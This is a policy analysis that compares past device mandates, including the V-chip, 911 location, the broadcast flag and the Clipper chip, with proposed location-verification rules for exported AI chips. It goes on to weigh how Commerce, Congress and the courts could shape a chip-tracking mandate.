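TV Technology's *Appeals Court Strikes Down Broadcast Flag* reported that broadcasters would ask Congress for the missing authority, and that their association's president warned viewers might lose "the very best programming". Congress never passed such a law, so the flag has no record of use, and the courts spared device makers the cost of adding it. Supporters had called the flag essential, but it turned out not to be, and CBS kept broadcasting in high definition without it.

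### The Clipper chip: a voluntary scheme with few buyers

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that attached to an ordinary telephone and encrypted its calls. Officials feared that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps, so the National Security Agency (NSA) hurriedly designed an alternative, the Clipper chip, which the government announced in April 1993. Blaze, who was a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories at the time, recounts these events in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011).

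Each Clipper chip had its own permanent key, and the government kept a copy in two halves at two agencies. The method, called key escrow, worked as follows:

- At the start of a call, the two devices agreed on a temporary key that scrambled that conversation.
- Each chip sent a short block of data that contained its serial number and the temporary key, locked with the chip's permanent key.
- Investigators with a wiretap read the serial number and asked the two agencies for their halves of the permanent key.
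- They joined the halves, unlocked the temporary key and decrypted the call.

Buyers paid more than $1,000 for each AT&T device. To win AT&T's cooperation, the government agreed to buy a significant number itself.

The Clipper chip was not strictly a mandate, since no law required anyone to use it. Instead, the government tried to spread it through purchases and easier exports. The government's leverage came from export controls, which at the time treated strong encryption as a weapon. Companies needed a State Department license to sell such encryption abroad, but the government offered to let them export Clipper products freely. It also adopted the scheme as a federal standard in February 1994 (Smid, *Escrowed Encryption Standard*, 1994).

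AT&T recalled its original device and replaced it with a Clipper version, but no other company made a full product with the chip. Critics asked why criminals would choose encryption that the police had announced they could read. They also doubted that the government could protect a database of everyone's keys and objected to trusting an encryption method that the NSA kept secret.

Blaze tested a later device, lent to him by the NSA, that used the same system. He found that users could get its strong encryption without giving the government access. The device forced users to send a block of data that investigators needed, and the receiving chip checked that the block looked valid. But the check was weak enough that a user could find a false block that passed. The New York Times reported the flaw on its front page in 1994.

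NIST, the federal standards agency, replied for the government on 2 June in its *Statement in Response to Blaze Key Escrow Paper*. It quoted Blaze as saying that his methods did not let an attacker read anyone's calls. It also pointed out that finding a false block took too long for a live phone call, and that anyone who wanted to avoid wiretaps had easier options, such as buying a different product. That last point was true, but it also gave good reason to doubt that Clipper would catch many criminals.

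Blaze thinks key escrow would have failed even without his discovery. The database of keys would have been a valuable target, and the chip required users to buy special hardware when software could increasingly encrypt calls at almost no extra cost. Officials tried to revive the idea under other names, but by the end of the decade they had given up and relaxed the export rules. According to Blaze, police encountered encryption in six of the 3,194 wiretaps reported for 2010, and it never kept them from getting the evidence.

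### Which conditions went with success

The table judges success in two ways, whether the feature reached devices and whether it then did its job.

| | V-chip | 911 location | Broadcast flag | Clipper chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear legal authority | Yes, a specific statute | Yes, over licensed carriers; statutes followed | No | None to require it; export rules as leverage |
| Low unit cost | Yes, about $5 to $20 | No, carriers needed new handsets or network equipment | Disputed | No, over $1,000 a device |
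| Visible benefit to the owner | Only for parents who wanted it | Yes, in an emergency | No | Strong encryption, but with police access |
| Cooperation by industry | Yes, after initial resistance | Partial | Studios and broadcasters in favor, device makers divided | One company |
| Flexible deadlines | Yes, one delay | Yes, many | Never tested | No deadline |
| Reached devices | Yes | Yes, late | No | Very few |
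| Did its job | For few families | Increasingly | No | No |

Clear legal authority has been the most reliable condition for getting a feature into devices. The V-chip and 911 rules had it, and the broadcast flag failed because the FCC lacked it. The authority doesn't have to come from a statute about the particular feature, since the FCC began the 911 program under its general power over carriers. But people may not use a feature even when a sound statute requires it, as happened with the V-chip.

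Low cost seems to help a mandate survive without being necessary. The cheap V-chip survived and the expensive Clipper chip failed, but the 911 location rules also survived, although they cost carriers a great deal. Cost does not explain the end of the broadcast flag either, because the court that struck it down did not rule on cost. A location ping would add almost nothing to the price of an AI processor that sells for $30,000 or more, so cost is unlikely to decide whether a mandate for AI chips succeeds.

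Whether owners benefit from a feature matters more to whether it works than to whether companies install it. Televisions came with V-chips whether or not buyers wanted them. Clipper depended entirely on willing buyers, who could get private calls more cheaply without government access. Owners of AI chips get no direct benefit from a location check. They could benefit indirectly through faster approval to buy chips, but only if the US government grants it.

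Industry cooperation is harder to judge because companies in an industry are seldom united. The film studios and broadcasters that wanted the broadcast flag did not make televisions. AT&T helped with the Clipper chip, but other companies did not follow. Cooperation was most useful for the V-chip, because manufacturers had already written a technical standard that the FCC could adopt. Adopting an industry standard for AI chips would be riskier, because one built around Nvidia's software would favor Nvidia over AMD.

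Flexible deadlines may have saved the two successful mandates, the V-chip and 911 location, but the FCC applied them differently. It gave television makers one extension, for a reason they could document, and then held to the new date. It gave phone companies so many extensions that requesting another became routine. Televisions' fixed design cycle explains part of the difference. Locating a phone was also a harder engineering problem than reading a rating, so not all of the carriers' requests were stalling. Recent drafts of the Chip Security Act allow a year to write a rule and include a power to waive it, so they could produce either pattern.

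Four cases are too few to separate the effects of five conditions, and other mandates might give a different ranking. Whatever the ranking, the 911 rules offer a practical model. The FCC told carriers how accurate their location data had to be and how often they had to meet that standard, and let them choose the method. The Chip Security Act's drafts also allow a choice of methods, but they set no numerical test. The Commerce Department could set one, such as the largest share of compliant chips that a system may wrongly flag in a month. It should apply the test country by country, as the FCC eventually did by county, so that good results in Europe could not offset bad ones in Malaysia.

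### Where the comparison with AI chips fails

Many companies made televisions, and the V-chip could work only if all of them, as well as the broadcasters, followed the same standard. Nvidia makes most of the chips that a location rule would cover, so the Commerce Department could reach most of the market by dealing with one company, and Nvidia can adopt a check without waiting for a law. It announced optional monitoring software in December 2025, and in November 2026 it said that some foreign cloud providers would have to use it. But Nvidia's size also gives it unusual influence, and in 2025 it had a better chance of persuading a president to remove a provision from a bill than any television maker would have had with the V-chip.

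The V-chip, 911 and broadcast-flag rules mostly affected Americans, who could write to the FCC, sue or vote, and nine library and consumer groups did win in court. Buyers of exported AI chips are foreign companies whose governments may object on their behalf but have no vote in Congress. These companies also have more reason than American television owners to distrust what the US government will do with the data. Clipper is the closest precedent on this point, because foreign customers would have been buying telephones that the US government could tap. The other three mandates provide little evidence of how foreign buyers react.

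The most important difference for enforcement is who holds the device. The V-chip's main opponent was a child with a remote control, and people who call 911 usually want to be found. A smuggler has the chip in hand, along with money, time and perhaps a government's help to defeat the check. An unused V-chip affects only one family, but smugglers would decline an optional location check, so it would fail in just the cases it exists for. The Annenberg findings about forgotten passwords therefore have little bearing on AI chips, but Blaze's experiments are highly relevant.

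Commerce also works under different law from the FCC, which lost the broadcast flag case in 2005 because its general powers stop when a transmission ends. Export law has no such limit, and Commerce already decides whether a covered chip may leave the country and on what terms. A court could still find that a particular chip rule went too far, but the 2005 decision is a poor guide to how it would reason.

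Export controls, which failed as leverage for the Clipper chip, should give the US government more leverage over AI chips. By the late 1990s strong encryption was software that programmers abroad could write or copy, so refusing an export license mainly hurt American sellers. Nobody can copy an advanced AI chip that way, and Chinese companies still pay several times the usual price for Nvidia's. This leverage will last only as long as the US keeps its lead in chips.

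### Does chip tracking repeat the Clipper chip?

Nvidia made this comparison in August 2025 in a post by its security chief, published in both English and Chinese, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*, so it was answering Beijing's suspicions as well as arguing against controls in Washington. The comparison had some force against the House bill as introduced, which at the time still called for a study of ways to stop unauthorized use. PC Perspective's *NVIDIA Says No To Backdoors In Their Hardware* (2025) called this a kill switch.

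Nvidia was inaccurate when it wrote that researchers had found flaws in Clipper that could let "malicious parties" tamper with the system. The flaw that Blaze published let users escape the government's access, but it did not let outsiders in, as both he and NIST said. Nvidia's claim that Clipper concentrated risk in one place is better supported, since anyone who stole the government's keys could have decrypted the calls of every Clipper user.

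The CAIS Action Fund's strongest reason for distinguishing a location ping from Clipper is that a ping reads no data, whereas Clipper was built to expose the content of private calls. Thieves who stole every location record would learn where valuable chips are, which is serious but far less so than reading the owners' data.

The group also points out that Clipper required new hardware and a ping doesn't. This is a weaker point, because owners can find a forced software update as unwelcome as a forced circuit. The group's remaining argument is that companies would run the checks openly and tell the government only after confirming a diversion, while Clipper was a classified program. The House committee's text of March 2026 no longer fits that description, because a company might have to report a chip that it couldn't account for. Openness is still a difference, but it depends on how companies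 build the checks.

Some proposed features are much closer to Clipper. Under a license to operate, the issuer's keys would be as tempting a target as Clipper's database. With his planned bill, Representative Foster would have to explain why a foreign customer should trust the holder of the keys, which Clipper's designers never did well. An audit, by contrast, has almost nothing in common with Clipper.

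Clipper is more useful as a warning about evasion. Someone who used Blaze's method could talk to an ordinary Clipper telephone without that phone detecting a problem, and investigators would discover this only when they tried to decrypt a call. A smuggler who unplugged a chip to avoid a ping would be easier to notice, but one who stole its signing key would be about as hard to detect as Blaze's user. The comparison therefore supports protecting those keys and inspecting some sites in person rather than abandoning location checks.

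The Clipper case also supports letting outsiders try to break a system before the law depends on it. The NSA kept most of Clipper's design secret, but it lent Blaze a device and agreed that he could publish. Within about a year of the chip's announcement, he found a weakness that its designers had either missed or accepted. Researchers can't yet test the location function of Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence in the same way because the company has not explained how it works.

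## If the bill becomes law: what Commerce, Congress and the courts could still change

As of 4 December 2026, the defense bill that would include the Chip Security Act was still pending. Senate majority leader John Thune has called new limits on chip exports highly probable, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia’s scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*. If Congress rejected the package, or failed to override a veto, the sponsors would have to start again in January. The next defense bill would probably not be ready before December 2027. Since Commerce would then get a year to write its rule, the first checks required by law might not begin until the end of 2028.

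If Trump signs the bill this month and the final text keeps the schedule of the June 2026 amendment, Commerce will have until December 2027 to finish its rule. The amendment is the best public guide to the department's powers, although negotiators may have changed it.

### The lightest and strictest rules Commerce could write

The June amendment leaves room for anything from a yearly stock count to regular pings from every exported chip.

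| Choice | A light rule | A strict rule |
|---|---|---|
| Method | The buyer counts its own chips | Every chip answers pings, and inspectors visit when something looks wrong |
| Frequency | Once a year | Daily or more often |
| Places | Real checks only in a few risky countries, and signed statements elsewhere | The same checks in every foreign country |
| Data | Each company keeps its own list | Commerce keeps a central record of each chip's location and user |
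| Missing chips | No duty to report | A report whenever a company can't account for a chip in a reasonable time |

The amendment accepts periodic "inventories at the end-user's approved destination" without saying who must do the counting, so Commerce could leave it to the buyer's employees. The main obstacle is the requirement that a mechanism allow "reliable verification" of whether a chip has gone to a forbidden country. A count by the people who might have sold the chips is unlikely to meet that requirement. The CSET researchers would also reject it, since only pings and in-person inspections passed their tests.

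"Periodic" could mean any interval. If an honest auditor counts chips once a year, detecting the theft of a chip at a random time would take six months on average. Quarterly counts would cut that to about six weeks. With daily pings, detection would take a few days, most of which the operator would spend ruling out a fault.

Commerce would also have to limit the list of covered products to those "designed or marketed" for data centers. A chipmaker could put the same silicon on a workstation card, and Commerce would then have to decide whether the card is covered. Companies that only manufacture chips for others, such as TSMC, would be exempt.

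The U.S. House of Representatives amendment accepts certificates from American companies and their subsidiaries, and it also mentions "an entity determined by the Secretary to be reliable". That could let a trusted Singaporean operator vouch for its own chips, removing one advantage American cloud companies have over it. But the condition attached to the certificates refers only to American companies, so Commerce would have to decide what the phrase means.

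Who holds the data matters most to foreign buyers. If chipmakers hold it, BIS has to ask for it, and customers must trust Nvidia with their inventories. If Commerce holds it, the amendment applies the confidentiality rule in section 1761(h) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the main export-control law. That section shields company information from public records requests, but it also lets congressional committees obtain it, and Representative Mast published the H200 approvals in November. A foreign operator could reasonably worry that a committee would publish its chip counts too.

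The waiver in the June amendment has no time limit, and Commerce could use it for every requirement at once. But if the department wanted a weak rule, it would be easier to recommend weak mechanisms at the start, because that requires no finding about foreign competition.

Trump's appointees would write the first rule, but a later administration would probably decide whether to strengthen it. The study of stronger mechanisms is due two years after enactment, or about December 2028, a month before Trump's term ends. Commerce could then take two more years to require any of those mechanisms, or choose not to require them.

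### Who would push for which rule

Industry would press for the light rule. Executives told the Wall Street Journal that a tracking mandate would discourage export deals. The Journal's article, which Hindustan Times republished, adds that the chip measures could also hurt Microsoft and OpenAI, which are trying to build data centers abroad.

Companies also have a legal reason to want fewer checks. The Business Times notes that export law treats deliberately avoiding a fact as knowing it. A company that receives daily reports and ignores a server that stops reporting gives prosecutors better evidence than a company that counts its stock once a year. An honest company could use the same records in its defense, so this motive is strongest for companies that doubt their customers.

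Representative Foster and location-technology companies such as GeoComply would want pings. AI-safety groups would probably accept a mixture of methods. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund defends on-site audits as a way to protect data centers that stay offline. Senator Warren's demand that every exported chip be tagged by country suggests she would favor a strict rule, but a complete register backed by inspections might satisfy her too.

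Nvidia's third option is to persuade Commerce to adopt Fleet Intelligence. Adopting it would look strict because the software reports far more often than an auditor could visit, but Nvidia has not yet explained how the software determines a chip's location.

Commerce will most likely write a middle-ground rule, with pings or inspections for smaller foreign operators in Southeast Asia and certificates for American cloud companies. Its November rule on remote access followed much the same pattern. Such a rule would focus effort where most known smuggling routes run, but it would also confirm foreign complaints that treatment depends on nationality.

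### Whether BIS could enforce a strict rule

The administration wants $450 million for BIS in fiscal year 2027, nearly double the current budget of roughly $235 million. Congress has not agreed to the increase. If it passes only stopgap funding this month, BIS will probably have to begin work on the rule with about the money it has now. The Chip Security Act would not help, because Congress would still have to appropriate the money for the ten additional employees, according to the Congressional Budget Office.

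BIS had only about a dozen export control officers stationed abroad in 2024, though the number may have grown since. The CSET researchers told Tavenner that BIS finds diversion mostly through trade and licensing data, intelligence, industry tips, companies' own disclosures and a limited number of overseas checks.

A rough calculation shows how much work a ping system could create for BIS. Suppose 1 million covered chips are abroad and one in a thousand fails to respond in a given week. If companies can explain 95 percent of those 1,000 failures, BIS would get 50 unexplained cases a week, or five for each of the ten new employees, who would also have other work. Officials could handle those cases from their desks, since many of the chips would share a server or a faulty connection, but they couldn't visit every site. A strict rule would therefore depend on private auditors, and Avellar notes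 that BIS has yet to set up a system to accredit them.

The agency's record on earlier chip rules is a further reason for doubt:

- BIS took a year to stop Nvidia from selling China chips designed to fall just below the first thresholds.
- It stopped enforcing the diffusion rule in May 2025 but formally rescinded it only in November 2026, according to Holland & Knight. For 18 months American companies had a rule on the books that the government had said it would ignore.
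- A House member has asked the government to enforce a Biden-era rule that chipmakers check their customers properly, as Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation* reports.
- Commerce approved about two dozen Chinese companies to buy H200s or assemble servers with them. The New York Times found firms with ties to blacklisted companies or military suppliers among them, according to Lau and colleagues.

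Political choices explain at least the last three items better than a lack of staff does, so a larger budget would not necessarily change them. The November rule on remote access is a better sign because it is detailed and strict. But the Treasury and the National Security Council directed it, so it is weaker evidence of what Commerce would do alone.

### What the courts could do

Courts would probably have little influence on the rule. The June amendment applies section 1762 of the Export Control Reform Act to chip security rules. That section exempts export-control decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the law under which companies usually sue federal agencies, so Nvidia could not sue under that law on the grounds that Commerce had acted arbitrarily or ignored Nvidia's comments.

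The exemption would also make a weak rule hard to challenge in court. The amendment tells Commerce to consult the public and meet deadlines, but an advocacy group would have trouble suing if Commerce missed those deadlines or accepted a buyer's yearly count as reliable. Congress would have to enforce those duties itself, through hearings, subpoenas and the agency's budget.

A company could still argue that Commerce had exceeded the powers Congress gave it. Courts sometimes hear such claims even when the Administrative Procedure Act doesn't apply, but the standard is very hard to meet. The claim would be strongest if Commerce used the new law to require a kill switch or new hardware, though even then Commerce could rely on its older export powers instead.

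Constitutional claims are also possible but look weak. In the 1990s, Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule requiring him to get a government license before publishing encryption code. A federal appeals panel ruled in 1999 that the rules violated the First Amendment, but the court withdrew that ruling to rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules before the rehearing. A chipmaker might argue that a mandate also violates the First Amendment by forcing it to write code. But firmware that answers a ping performs a task and expresses no opinion, and Nvidia already writes similar code for its own purposes.

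The best opportunity to contest the rule might come when BIS first tries to fine a company under it. The company could dispute BIS's reading of the rule at a hearing. That would take years, and the decision would concern one company's conduct, such as whether it had waited too long to report a missing server. The November rule on remote access is more vulnerable to a challenge because its legal basis is uncertain.

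### Chips used inside the United States

Export-control law gives Commerce no general power to decide what features a chip must have if it stays in the United States. The law covers shipments out of the country, shipments between foreign countries and transfers within a foreign country. It also restricts some domestic activity. A company breaks the law if it sells chips to an American buyer knowing that the buyer will smuggle them, and it may need a license to share controlled technology with a foreign employee in the United States.

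The June amendment exempts chips inside the United States, but lets Commerce demand information from anyone who helps to design, make, sell or guard a chip being exported. A distributor in Texas might therefore have to hand over records about a sale to Malaysia, but not about an ordinary sale to a company in Dallas.

Congress could extend the mandate to chips sold in the United States, but it would need a different kind of law. The V-chip statute is the obvious model, since Congress can regulate products sold across state lines. A domestic mandate would create new opponents because every American data center would have to comply. Preventing smuggling is a limited justification for that burden, since only some diverted chips are first bought in the United States.

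### Foster's plan for 2027

Foster says he will introduce a stricter bill next year. It would require a license to operate an advanced processor, and each chip would have to verify its license before connecting, according to Infobae. The current bill would only let the government learn where a chip is, so officials who found a diverted server in Shanghai could not disable it.

This revives the boot lock that the Chip Security Act left out. The independent experts Reuters interviewed in 2025 agreed that tracking technology was readily available. They reached no such agreement about the boot lock, which would need much more testing.

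Foster has not publicly settled whether the license would apply only to exported chips. If it did, a smuggler could buy unlocked chips from an American dealer. Locking every chip at the factory would cover that route, but American hospitals and banks would then depend on a license server too. That version would work better against smuggling but would be much harder to pass.

Issuing the licenses would also strain BIS. If each of 1 million chips needed a new key every 90 days, the issuer would send out about 4 million keys a year, or 11,000 a day. Software could easily handle this volume, but a fault could idle thousands of chips at once, and Avellar describes BIS's technology as outdated. Chipmakers could run the system instead, but Congress would then be giving Nvidia the power to switch off its customers' chips.

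The new Congress will be friendlier to Foster. Democrats will have at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, by Lau and colleagues' count. If every Democrat supported his bill, it would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most bills require, and about 31 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators to override a veto.

Some of those Republicans might come from the Chip Security Act's cosponsors. The U.S. House bill's later supporters include the Republicans Jay Obernolte, Brian Fitzpatrick and Michael Lawler and the Democrats Brad Sherman and Jill Tokuda. But they signed on to a bill mainly about locating chips. Foster says the Nvidia scandal has increased his colleagues' support, but the support he describes is also for location checks.

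Committee politics could slow the plan. The House Foreign Affairs Committee handles export controls, but Foster sits on the Science Committee. A select panel on AI might give the plan another venue, and Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become speaker, declined in October to rule one out. Some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against such a panel to keep their own jurisdiction.

Possible allies outside Congress include AI-safety groups and an advocacy organization for AI regulation and export restrictions that Alex Bores, a Democratic member of the New York Assembly, recently helped found. Nvidia, the cloud companies and probably many foreign governments would oppose them. In 2025, Nvidia denied Chinese claims that it could disable its chips remotely, but it could not make that denial under Foster's bill.

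For these reasons, a license to operate seems unlikely to become law before 2029. Congress might more easily agree to test it on a small number of chips, or to add it back to the study that the Chip Security Act requires.

### Events that could tighten, weaken or reverse a mandate

Proof of a large diversion would be the most likely cause of a stricter rule. The Justice Department is still investigating Megaspeed, and Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer has promised inquiries into Nvidia's leadership and the administration. If investigators found that smuggled servers came from sites that auditors had approved, Commerce would have a strong reason to switch to pings, which it could do by changing its own rule, without a vote in Congress. If they found that the chips came from American dealers, that would instead support a domestic requirement.

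If the mandate weakens, the most likely cause is delay. RealClearDefense's *Congress Must Keep China Out of Our Defense Supply Chains* (2026) reports that the 2019 defense bill required military suppliers to stop using certain Chinese materials, but contractors won an extra year in 2023. Trade associations are now asking for further delays and waivers before new bans begin on 1 January 2027. The article accuses the Information Technology Industry Council, which also opposes chip tracking, of fighting a rule on circuit boards for years and then complaining that its members could not comply without the rule.

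In the article, people who advocated the bans attack those associations and give little space to the difficulty of replacing Chinese suppliers. Still, the sequence of extensions resembles the one for 911 location. The materials law also survived, and in July Trump ordered the Pentagon to stop issuing most waivers from January.

A trade bargain with China could undo much of the mandate without repealing it. The Business Times argues that statutes would stop a future president from trading chip controls away "over dinner", which is true of a ban on sales but less true of a rule whose contents Commerce decides. BIS has already suspended one rule during talks with Beijing. In September 2025 it extended its restrictions on blacklisted companies to firms at least half owned by them. Six weeks later, after Trump and Xi Jinping reached a truce, it suspended the extension for a year. A president could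 not suspend the Chip Security Act so openly, but he could have Commerce choose yearly counts or leave violations unpunished. Beijing would probably ask for other concessions first, since it has lobbied harder against the Match Act's limits on chipmaking equipment.

A security flaw in the tracking software would strengthen the case for audits. Nvidia has not reported any attack through the flaws it has fixed in Fleet Intelligence. A demonstrated attack would give Beijing and other governments a much stronger reason to restrict purchases than the untested claims about the H20 did. If Commerce had required one company's tool everywhere, it might have to suspend the whole rule, whereas allowing several methods would let it move customers to inspections while engineers repaired the software.

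Allies could refuse, but there is little evidence that they would. Singapore and Malaysia have agreed to cooperate with the November rule, which requires more of them than a location check would. European governments are more likely to object to where the data goes.

Allies also have fewer alternatives than they did when CSIS warned that buyers might turn to European or Israeli chipmakers. Under the November rule, factories anywhere need a license to transfer certain advanced chips unless the designer has a trusted status, and Holland & Knight says Israeli designers cannot qualify for one version of that status. Israeli designers without individual approval face immediate disruption. This makes buyers less likely to switch to an Israeli supplier, but it gives Israel, an American ally, a grievance.

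A serious AI accident could help Foster's bill more than it would change the location rule. If he introduces the bill in January, Congress will have a suitable bill to consider after an accident, which it did not have after the break-ins of 2026. An accident would help the bill most if the dangerous system were running in a foreign data center, beyond the reach of American courts.
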